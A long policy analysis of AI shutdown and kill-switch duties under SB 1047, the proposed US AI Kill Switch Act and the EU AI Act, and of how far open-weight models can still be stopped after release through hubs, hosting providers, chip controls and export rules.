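Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports. That list does not include a duty to be able to shut a model down, so another state could perhaps still pass a standalone version of SB 1047's shutdown clause.

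The House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July. The bill was still pending before Energy and Commerce in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). H.R. 9917 has also not advanced beyond introduction, so neither bill binds anyone yet.

### Withdrawal and recall in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which is in force, took its definitions of withdrawal and recall from European product-safety law. It applies them to "AI systems", the finished products that people use, which may contain a model. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means any measure that aims to have a system that has reached deployers returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled.

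These definitions suit physical products better than model weights. A manufacturer can count the toasters it sold, and a customer who returns one no longer has it, but someone who sends a file back to its publisher still has the file. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims at, though, so a publisher might carry out a recall by asking every business it knows is using the model to switch it off, even if some refused. SB 1047 was stricter about the result, because it required the ability to end a model's operation, but it covered fewer copies so that the duty would be possible to meet.

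The recall definition also refers to deployers, but the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A hobbyist with a copy on a home computer therefore seems to be outside the recall definition.

Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model take measures to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can accept the provider's own commitments and make them binding. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for systems, so the Commission would presumably apply those definitions to models.

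A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If Birch's entire turnover were €900 million, the maximum fine would be €27 million, which is less than two days of the maximum daily fine for disobeying an order under H.R. 9917. For Cedar, with a turnover of €40 million, the maximum would be €15 million, or 37.5 percent of its turnover.

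The Commission can address such a request only to the provider. If Cedar received one, it could delete its page and write to its customers, but it would have no more power over a stranger's copy than Runway had over the replacement for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Separately, when an AI system presents a risk, national authorities can require whoever supplies or professionally uses it in their country to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within fifteen working days. This lets a French authority act against a French company that has built Cedar's model into a product, whether or not Cedar cooperates.

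### What the European open-source exemptions leave in place

One of the AI Act's two exemptions for open-source AI covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The Act does not apply to these systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its prohibitions, or have to meet its transparency rules, for example because they interact with people or generate images. The authorities' power to withdraw a risky system would therefore not ordinarily reach an open-source system outside those categories.

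The other exemption covers general-purpose models. It applies when the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. GLM-5.2's MIT licence would meet the first requirement. Moonshot's licence for K3 probably would not, because it places conditions on larger businesses.

A provider that qualifies for the open-licence exemptions does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on its model, and one based outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there. Qualifying providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 93, the Commission can still request that they withdraw or recall a model.

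Both kinds of relief for models end if the model has systemic risk. Cedar's model, trained with $150 million worth of computing, would very likely exceed 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Cedar would then need a representative in the EU even if it were based in Shenzhen, so the Commission would at least have someone to contact.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, include a different kind of stop duty. Some systems used in medicine, hiring and policing count as high-risk, and their providers will have to design them so that a person overseeing one can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The duty applies to the system in use, so it could cover a diagnostic tool built on a modified copy of Cedar's model and running on a hospital's own server. The person able to stop it would be someone at the hospital.

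## The objection that a shutdown duty bans open release

Since nobody can stop a downloaded copy, many critics of SB 1047 concluded that a duty to be able to shut a model down would outlaw publishing its weights, even if no clause said so. Such a rule would be a de facto ban, one that exists in effect but not in words. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The duty covers every copy of the model, including copies that other people have downloaded.
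2. A developer cannot stop copies it has published.
3. Nobody may lawfully do something that makes it impossible to meet a legal duty.
4. So a developer may not lawfully publish its weights.

The conclusion follows if the premises above are true. Both sides accepted that a developer cannot stop copies it has published, but they disagreed about which copies the law covered.

### Critics and defenders in 2024

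In June 2024, when the Assembly committee rewrote the bill, its analysis quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models, "impeding their ability to open-source" them. A month later, Fortune (2024) listed the bill's critics, including large technology companies, venture capitalists, start-ups, open-source organisations and the researchers Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist. Li argued that the "kill switch" clause would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot control open-source models after release.

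Brooks (2024) made the same point in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. He noted that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in the past month, and that no developer could "rescind digital files held by millions of people". Brooks knew the problem first-hand as head of public policy at Stability AI, which had funded Stable Diffusion 1.5. Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, worried about unintended consequences from the bill's treatment of open-source models. An *Open Letter* to Governor Newsom asked for a veto because the bill would "stifle open-source AI development".

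Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, rejected this objection. He told Lawfare that he supported open source, and said elsewhere that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open-source". But he also promised to narrow the shutdown duty and to clarify that open developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then told the open-source community that it "can rest easy".

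### Whether an impossible duty forbids publishing

The argument's legal step from an impossible duty to a ban is sounder than it may look. The committee's June text required operators of large computing clusters to keep certain customer records for seven years. An operator that burned its records after one year could hardly defend itself by saying it could no longer produce them, since it had destroyed them itself. A developer that published its weights would be in the same position if its shutdown duty covered the published copies.

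SB 1047 required developers to have the shutdown capability before training began, when they would hold the only copies of the model. A developer that later published the weights might therefore have claimed that it had met the duty at the required time. A court would probably not have accepted this, because the capability would serve no purpose if a company could give it up as soon as training ended.

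The other way around the duty is to pay the penalty and keep the model available. In *AI #179 Part 2*, written soon after the AI Kill Switch Act appeared in July 2026, thezvi points out that a company could afford the maximum fine of $20 million a day if it would otherwise have to stop selling its model. He says a court's power to order compliance is what matters. The U.S. House text allows Homeland Security to refer violations to the Attorney General for a civil action, so a company could not count on paying and carrying on. The text also forgives technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, but a publisher can never correct its inability to shut down a model whose weights it has released.

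### Whether the duty covered every copy

The objection was strongest before 5 June 2024. If "a person" in the shutdown definition meant anyone, the bill would have banned open release of the models it covered. The 5 June exclusion for standard licences removed this problem for licences like MIT's.

The committee's rewrite later that month accidentally brought the problem back, because a reader could reasonably take the unqualified phrase "a covered model" to include one the developer had published. Li came out against the bill after this change, so Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) hesitates to say that she misrepresented it.

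But the June text amounted to the de facto ban Li described only if a court corrected one drafting fault in the definition and read the other literally. Read literally throughout, the definition also counted pausing a training run as a full shutdown, so a developer that could pause training could have published whatever it liked.

The final text corrected both, and the argument fails against it. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi called the claim that the shutdown requirement bans open source "pure misunderstanding or fabrication". That is fair to anyone who kept making the claim about the final wording, but not to those who had read the spring draft. Brookings makes the opposite mistake when it states that earlier versions unambiguously required the developer to control the model. Neither the spring draft nor the 5 June text did. By 23 August, Brooks attributed the shutdown problem to "earlier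 drafts" and had moved on to other clauses.

The AI Kill Switch Act raises the question again for Birch, the invented firm that both hosts and publishes its model, because the bill does not limit the duty to copies Birch controls. Lieu said in an August television interview that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Officials would probably agree with him, but a sponsor's interview would not bind a court.

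### Deterrence without a ban

A law can discourage companies from publishing weights without making publication illegal or impossible. Brooks concedes that nothing in SB 1047 expressly prohibited open technology. He says this made the bill troubling, because legislators can restrict open release indirectly without the scrutiny that an explicit ban would attract. He predicted that "few, if any, developers" would choose to release open models under the bill.

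Suppose a company expects to gain $20 million in customers and reputation by publishing a model. Its lawyers think there is a 2 percent chance that somebody will use the model to cause $500 million of damage and that a jury will blame the company for publishing it. The expected loss is $10 million, so the company publishes. If vague law leads the lawyers to raise their estimate to 5 percent, the expected loss becomes $25 million, and the company keeps the weights private.

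The same vague rule burdens a publisher more than a company that only hosts its model. The hosting company can tighten its filters or close accounts when it first sees signs of misuse, which reduces both the damage and its chance of losing in court. The publisher can't do this for copies people have already downloaded, so it has to judge the risk correctly before release.

Several clauses in SB 1047 could have had the effect of banning open release. One required "reasonable" protections against "unsafe post-training modifications" of the covered model and of all derivatives "controlled by the developer". The words about control might have applied only to derivatives, an ambiguity that legislators removed from the definition of shutdown. Open release exists partly to let other people modify a model, so a cautious lawyer would have seen this clause as a legal risk. The protections had to be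 "appropriate" to the risk, which would have helped a publisher in court but given it little certainty beforehand.

The bill also made developers responsible for other people's fine-tuning, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection itself had doubts about this. Leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples begins to change a model's behaviour, and the committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times fewer. Yet the original developer would have remained responsible for its model until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original computing. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible", and proposed letting a state agency adjust the computing threshold from 2027. The final bill added the $10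 million threshold, and Brooks objected that developers would have to guarantee their models even against $10 million of modification by sophisticated criminals.

"Guarantee" overstates what the bill required. Researchers at Caltech had similarly complained that proving a model safe in every possible use was "virtually impossible", but the bill at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed to the change to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law.

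Under the final text, a developer would have been liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model had caused or materially enabled harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere would not have counted. The Attorney General could have sought penalties only once harm had occurred or was imminent. Brooks's comparison with software libraries that criminals use in malware does not hold under these conditions, because few such libraries would contribute decisively to a disaster.

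They do not remove the risk for a publisher whose model is dangerous. Brookings notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury that heard this might well decide that publishing a model with dangerous abilities was unreasonable, whatever safeguards the developer had added.

### How much the bill added to existing law

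Brookings answers that this matters only to the extent that existing law does not already require reasonable care. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy writer Dean Ball takes the other side, arguing that open-source software succeeded partly because developers could disclaim liability, and that the bill would undermine that ability. He called it "a kind of purgatory for open models".

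Ball is right that disclaimers have protected programmers, but they work mainly against people who accept the licence. If someone used a published model to attack a hospital that had never accepted the licence, the disclaimer would be a poor defence against the hospital's lawsuit. Most victims of the disasters SB 1047 covered would not have accepted the licence either, so the bill probably changed less than Ball suggests.

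Ball's more specific complaints are stronger. Developers would have had to send the Attorney General an annual letter describing how their safety plans might fall short. He writes that this would in effect force open developers to state that open-weight models are less secure, and that others could later use the statement against them. He also thought that courts would decide what counts as "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, and that users could already manipulate almost any model into giving them. A company could comply with every requirement and still not know its legal position until a trial.

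Critics also feared that officials would later change who SB 1047 covered. This fear was mostly misplaced, because the new board could adjust the computing thresholds but could not lower the $100 million cost threshold. thezvi mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident of that.

The fear that a shutdown duty would ban open release has more basis under the AI Kill Switch Act, because Homeland Security could extend the duty to firms that only publish weights when it updates the definitions each year. thezvi expects open-weight advocates to worry about this, since those firms could not comply. He replies that the bill "changes nothing", because a government that wanted a de facto ban already has other tools.

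The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately through an "is informed" letter, according to Lawfare, and a Biden-era rule briefly put model weights on the export-control list. But the June letter to Anthropic rested on an untested legal theory and led to a lawsuit within two weeks. A definition that Congress required Homeland Security to revise every year would be much harder to challenge.

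A change in the definition matters most to firms like Cedar, which publishes weights and hosts nothing. Cedar could publish lawfully in 2027 and come under the duty in 2028, when it could no longer do anything about the copies. Congress could prevent this by providing that a new definition never applies to weights a developer has already published.

### Evidence that companies held models back

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before any developer had to decide on a release under it, so the bill provides no evidence of whether these fears were justified. Critics' main prediction, reported by Bloomberg Law, was that companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability and leave small start-ups with nothing to build on.

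Legal uncertainty can affect who a large developer gives its weights to. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, published in September 2024, gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the versions that could process images. Meta had blamed unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training, not about shutting models down.

Z.ai and Moonshot published GLM-5.2 and K3 in the summer of 2026, when the EU's rules for general-purpose models already included a power to request a recall. This is some evidence that such a power does not deter open release, but it is not conclusive, because the Commission could not enforce the rules until August and Chinese companies may care less about them than a company with large European offices.

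On 24 July 2026, a day after Lieu introduced his bill, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral AI, published a letter supporting open weights. Digitalic's *AI kill switch, Nvidia e Microsoft difendono i modelli avanzati* (2026) describes the letter as a reply to the bill and a warning against using safety as a reason to close AI. thezvi thinks the companies were reacting to a possible American ban on Chinese open models. OpenAI and Google signed later, although both sell access to hosted models, which suggests that they gave up little by signing. The letter contains no evidence that any company changed a release because of the bill.

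### The complaint that publishing escapes the duty

Many people who want stricter rules object to the exemption for the opposite reason. A stop duty that covers only the copies a developer controls applies to models that are easy to stop but not to models that nobody can stop. In 2024, thezvi made this complaint about SB 1047.

In 2026, thezvi repeated the point, writing that open-weight models are "exempt three times over" from the AI Kill Switch Act because they are unsafe in precisely the way the bill addresses. That is accurate for Cedar but overstated for Birch, whose hosted service makes it a covered entity.

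In June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter stopped Anthropic's hosted models in the same week that Chinese companies made capable models available to everyone, which illustrates the complaint. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control only works on something that exists in one place, and that it can provide time but not safety. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Transformer concedes that the Chinese releases do not prove parity with Mythos, and CAISI's exploit tests showed GLM-5.2 well behind. The complaint will be stronger if open models catch up, which thezvi expects to happen within about a year.

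The difference in cost is smaller than it sounds, because a company that hosts its model can already switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours. A duty to keep that ability adds little expense beyond paperwork and audits. The exemption is therefore a weak reason to complain about unfair competition. Its main drawback is that the law does not cover a kind of model that may be just as dangerous.

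Publishing its weights would not by itself free a developer from the duty. Under SB 1047 the developer would still have had to be able to shut down its own servers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Alder, which earns $900 million from hosting, would escape the duty only if it stopped hosting or its revenue fell below $500 million. Few companies would give up that much money to avoid a duty they can meet easily. A small developer that had not yet chosen a business model might be more tempted, since publishing without hosting would keep it outside the bill however many people used its model.

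The more worrying case is a company that publishes its weights just before an expected shutdown order. Suppose Alder learns that Homeland Security is investigating its model and releases the weights that night. When the order arrives, Alder switches off its servers and can argue that it has obeyed. Its customers move to other hosting providers, which keep the model running. H.R. 9917 does not forbid the release, because it does not regulate publication.

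California's legislators had already closed a cruder version of the same gap. An early draft of SB 1047 exempted derivatives from most of its requirements and counted an exact copy as a derivative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection realised that a developer could copy its model onto other hardware and claim the exemption for the copy, so it rewrote the bill to make developers responsible for both the original and the copy.

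### Whether responsibility should follow control

The usual defence of the exemption is that developers should be responsible only for what they can control. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because the developer could not foresee or block every use. Lieu said in August that with open weights "you can't really work with the companies to fix their models", because people change the models however they like after release. He called this a difficult problem, and he did not rule out including open-weight models in an alert system later.

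The principle is right about who should stop a running copy. A hosting provider can switch off its copy of Cedar's model and Cedar cannot, so an order should go to the provider. Fining Cedar every day for a copy on a stranger's computer would not stop that copy.

If responsibility follows control, Cedar is still responsible for choosing to publish the model, because it controlled the only copies until then. A law can reasonably require Cedar to disclose whether it tested the model and what it found. Lieu compared his bill to crash testing for cars, but car makers test before they sell, and his bill applies after something has gone wrong. His comparison supports a check on release better than it supports a kill switch.

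### Whether a law can avoid both complaints

thezvi doubts that any law could satisfy open-weight advocates. The first analysis of the FRONTIER Act he saw concluded that the bill did not kill open source, but condemned it anyway because a regulator could move the thresholds. In his view a law cannot let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides, and also deal with catastrophic risks. "Pick at most one," he tells his readers.

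He is right if the law must never restrict any open model. But the complaint that won the most support in 2024 was narrower. Critics objected that a bill would ban open release as a side effect of a duty nobody could meet. Drafters can avoid that by limiting the stop duty to copies a developer controls and writing a separate rule for the decision to publish that applies equally to open and hosted models. Existing measures differ in how far they do this.

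| Measure | Must a developer be able to stop other people's copies? | Can anyone prevent publication of a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | No | Yes, a court could in a serious enough case |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear for a firm that both hosts and publishes | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes, the Commerce Department, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, the European Commission can request restrictions and fine a provider that refuses |

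SB 1047 therefore came close to avoiding both complaints. It had a narrow shutdown duty and a separate clause that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The committee had strengthened that clause in June because the earlier wording, which only required developers to "refrain" from release, might not have amounted to a prohibition.

Federal negotiators seem to be moving in a similar direction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, first reported by Reuters, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A power to block release can work on open weights as well as hosted models if officials use it before the weights are published. Whether open developers could accept it would depend on how the law defined "unsafe"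 and who had to prove it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has taken the related position that open-weight models should not be banned but every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing.

Under such a law, some developers could not publish their weights, but they would know why and could dispute the reason with evidence about their own model. thezvi accepted this consequence in 2024, writing that a company that cannot publish a model without negligently risking catastrophe should not publish it. Ball did not think the evidence justified such a rule at the time, but he allowed that if models became dangerous enough, something like SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to respond. In July 2026 he wrote that many of the risks the bill was meant to address were "manifestly happening in the real world".

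## What can still be stopped after release

A power to block publication can no longer stop the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since the summer of 2026. But most people who use these models depend on a hub that stores the file, a company that runs the model for them, a cloud firm that rents out processors, or an employer that owns the computer. Governments can give orders to all of these. Each order stops some copies, and its value depends largely on how easily users can get or run the model elsewhere.

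### Model hubs

A hub can delete any file on its own servers, and it must do so when a court or government with authority over it gives a valid order. *Responsibility follows control*, from dri.es, points out that a model repository also decides what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on uploads and how it restricts access. Hugging Face could therefore take milder steps, such as requiring registration to download a suspect model or attaching a warning to it, while officials decide what to do.

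Deleting a file from a hub ends new downloads there, but users can turn to hubs in other countries, such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China.

The best measured case is Civitai's 2025 removal of image models made to imitate real people. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and 404 Media found about 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face. If all 5,000 came from Civitai, roughly one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared there. The true share could be higher, since nobody counted the copies on smaller sites or in private collections. Even so, most of the deleted models don't seem to have reappeared on Hugging Face, the most obvious alternative, and that is a real reduction in supply. It is less reassuring for people whose likenesses are among the 5,000, and the models that people upload again are probably the ones they most want to use.

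### California's rule for hosting platforms

From 1 January 2027, California will regulate hubs directly under AB 853, a 2025 bill that amended the state's AI Transparency Act. The rule covers any website or app that offers Californians the weights or source code of a generative AI system for download. It forbids them to "knowingly" make available a system that leaves out the disclosures the Act requires. These are hidden, machine-readable marks in images, video and audio giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The Act does not require marks in text, so the rule does not affect GLM-5.2.

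The rule applies to hubs of every size, including a university that mirrors a few models for its students. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one file left up for thirty days could cost a hub $150,000.

Because the rule covers only hubs that act "knowingly", it does not make them test the files that people upload, and Hugging Face could hardly test thousands of new models a day. A hub is therefore safe if nobody has told it that a model lacks the marks, for example when someone uploads a fine-tuned copy without mentioning that they removed the marking step. Once the hub receives a convincing report, it has to take the file down or risk the penalty. Deliberately avoiding such reports might not protect it, because courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

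Only producers of systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users must add the marks, so a hub probably has to worry about the models of only a dozen or so companies. It is unclear how a court would count the monthly users of a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, which runs on people's own computers. SB 1000, a bill awaiting a vote in the state Assembly at the end of August 2026, would remove the million-user threshold. A student who published a modified image generator would then have to add the marks, and hubs could not knowingly host the model without them. A hub's lawyers might then prefer to block whole categories of uploads.

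The Act covers labelling, not dangerous abilities, and it has no effect after the download. The software that adds the mark is usually separate from the weights, and a user who has both can delete that software. Still, the rule is a useful precedent for a duty on hubs to stop a model, because it requires only what a hub can do.

### Hosting providers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off its copy within minutes. An order to such companies also affects many users at once. Chinese models accounted for roughly 61 percent of the tokens that the OpenRouter marketplace processed in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review.

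But customers can move almost as quickly. A program that uses GLM-5.2 through one host can switch to another with little more than a new address and access key. If the US government ordered every American host to drop GLM-5.2, foreign hosts could take over their customers the same afternoon. Officials might also overlook a host that offered the model under a different name, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2, or a company that ran it only for its own staff.

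American officials do not yet have a power designed for this purpose, since neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act has passed. They can impose sanctions, which usually forbid Americans to do business with the sanctioned company. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction the companies behind them.

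The effect of sanctions on a developer would depend on the model's licence. A large hosting business needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3, so sanctions against Moonshot would probably force it to stop. The same business needs no agreement with Z.ai to run GLM-5.2, because the MIT licence already gives everyone permission. If Z.ai were sanctioned, the business could argue that it had no dealings with Z.ai, though its lawyers might tell it to drop the model anyway.

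### Renting the hardware

A user whose host shuts down can still download the weights and run them on rented processors. The costs that Maiwald and colleagues gave for their fine-tuning experiments imply a price of about $4 an hour for one H100. At that price, the hardware needed just to hold each model would cost the following amounts:

| Model | H100s needed | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
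|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as published | 20 | $80 | $57,600 |
| GLM-5.2, at 4 bits per weight | 5 | $20 | $14,400 |
| gpt-oss-120b, at 4 bits per weight | 1 | $4 | $2,880 |

A host spreads these costs over thousands of customers, who pay only for the answers they get. Someone who rents the processors alone must pay for all of them, even when they are idle, and know how to set them up. If every willing host dropped K3, most of its casual users would probably choose another model. An order to hosts would hardly inconvenience people who use gpt-oss-120b, since they could buy or rent a single accelerator, or Stable Diffusion 1.5, which runs on an ordinary home computer with a graphics card.

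The difference matters less for an attacker with some money, since five hours with K3 would cost $400. A data-centre machine with a ten-gigabit connection could download the whole file in about twenty minutes, so a competent team could have its own copy running the same day. Pressure on hosts is therefore much better at stopping casual misuse of the largest models than at stopping a planned attack.

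Officials could also intervene through the cloud firms that rent out the processors. These firms know who is paying, but not normally which model a customer is running. They could search customers' disks for K3's files, but customers could encrypt the files, and honest customers would object to the search. A more practical rule would require cloud firms to verify the identity of anyone who rents twenty or more accelerators at once. This would cover people running the largest models, along with many customers doing something else, and would miss everyone running a small model.

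### Chip suppliers

Governments can restrict who buys or rents AI chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule, with immediate effect, on remote access to advanced American chips. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

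According to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*, suppliers also need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 330 advanced Nvidia chips.

The threshold is high because the rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from training new models on American chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running a published one takes few. With H100s, a Chinese company could stay just under the limit and still run sixteen copies of K3, sixty-six of GLM-5.2 or more than three hundred of gpt-oss-120b. The limit also depends on who rents the chips and how many they rent, whatever model they run.

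Controls on sales do not affect chips that people already own, and smuggling may get around them. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a growing grey market and more efficient software have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It concludes that people will get round any single control, so governments should combine several. That seems right for the largest models with published weights. Chip controls can make it slower and more expensive to run many copies of K3, but no plausible export rule would stop people from running a model that fits on one accelerator.

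### Organisations that use the model

An organisation can stop a model on its own computers more reliably than an outsider can, because it knows its machines, can delete files from them, has authority over its staff and can check the result. A government has this power over its own departments, and the United States has used it against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order on 24 July 2026 requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order became public in October. It relies on a 2018 law on the security of federal technology purchases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Agencies can ask for an exception or more time, for example if removal would harm essential work. The order does not cover national security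 systems, for which the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issue their own orders.

The order also applies to other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" (IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026). An agency may not know that a supplier built its document-search tool on a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, and may struggle to find out if the supplier doesn't disclose it. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) calls these third-party products a major tracking challenge and notes that the order does not affect private computers or personal use.

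Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and hosted service. DeepSeek collects personal data when users open accounts, and federal employees' prompts could reach the Chinese authorities. Neither problem arises when an agency runs downloaded weights on an isolated server. The department also warned that the models could contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. An order limited to the app and the hosted service would have dealt with the better-documented risks. Because the order also covered the weights, the department did not have to decide which installations were safe.

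China's commerce ministry objected that the order disregarded understandings between the two countries' leaders and called on Washington to revoke it, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

A private company can also stop using a model, or restrict what it does. The builder of a product decides what data the model can read, which tools it can operate and which of its actions need a person's approval. A bank that doubts a model's safety can leave it running but remove its access to payments. Regulators who already supervise banks or hospitals could order such limits without a law about model weights. But regulators seldom supervise the people most likely to misuse a model deliberately.

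### Private users

A court can order someone to delete a model, and the police can seize their computer, but only once the authorities know who has a copy. A government could also make it a crime to possess particular weights, and many people would then delete them. The police would find the remaining copies mainly when they searched computers for other reasons, and someone already using the model for fraud would have little to lose by keeping it.

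The Atlantic Council, which opposes a general ban on Chinese open models, sums up the alternative as "Regulate conduct, not code". For private users this is usually the better approach, because fraud leaves victims and records that investigators can follow, while keeping a model on a laptop does not. But punishment comes after the harm, which is tolerable for fraud but not for an attack that could kill many people.

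### Export controls on a published file

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an export letter. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) begins from that letter and argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places that people must pass through to get what they need. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint for Fable 5, but Z.ai stopped being one for GLM-5.2 when it published the weights.

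American export rules have so far not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule exempted publicly available models. According to Tech Policy Press, the practical reason is that nobody can contain the global spread of weights after publication. The Commerce Department also said at the time that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks.

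A second exemption covered any closed model less capable than the best published one, since nobody would have much reason to smuggle it. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models from the licence requirement.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but never formally removed the text. According to the National Law Review, Commerce could revive the rule without a new rulemaking. Under the rule, Commerce claimed authority even over weights that foreign companies trained in facilities built around American chips. If Commerce had been enforcing it in July 2026, and Moonshot had used American chips and enough computing, Commerce could have claimed authority over K3 during the eleven days before Moonshot published the weights. Publication would then have exempted K3.

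Commerce could abolish the exemption and require a licence for publishing powerful weights, but this would work only on developers it can punish. One Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of their users, "destroying the core of open access". Another warns that ending American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. That objection is strong while Chinese companies keep publishing weights, but it would be much weaker if Beijing stopped them.

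In July 2026 China's commerce ministry was reportedly discussing tighter export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), including limits on sending weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. A proposal for new controls followed. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of weights abroad now but wants it known that it can. Such controls could keep Z.ai's next model inside China but could not recall GLM-5.2, whose foreign users would gradually fall behind if no successor reached them.

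Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the products and services around them, so that customers come to depend on the seller, which gives the seller leverage. A business that buys hosting and support from Alibaba could lose both overnight, even though nobody could take back the copy of Qwen on its own disk.

### Proposals to bar Chinese models

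In 2026 the US government considered several measures against Chinese open models. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

The Entity List is a trade blacklist. American firms need a licence to supply a listed company with goods, software or technology that the export rules cover. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that a listing would in practice have barred American companies from using the listed developers' models without a licence. That goes beyond what the list normally does, because a firm that downloads DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face isn't supplying DeepSeek with anything. If DeepSeek were listed, a firm that sent it technical improvements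 might need a licence, and some companies would avoid its models to be safe, but nobody would have to switch off a copy.

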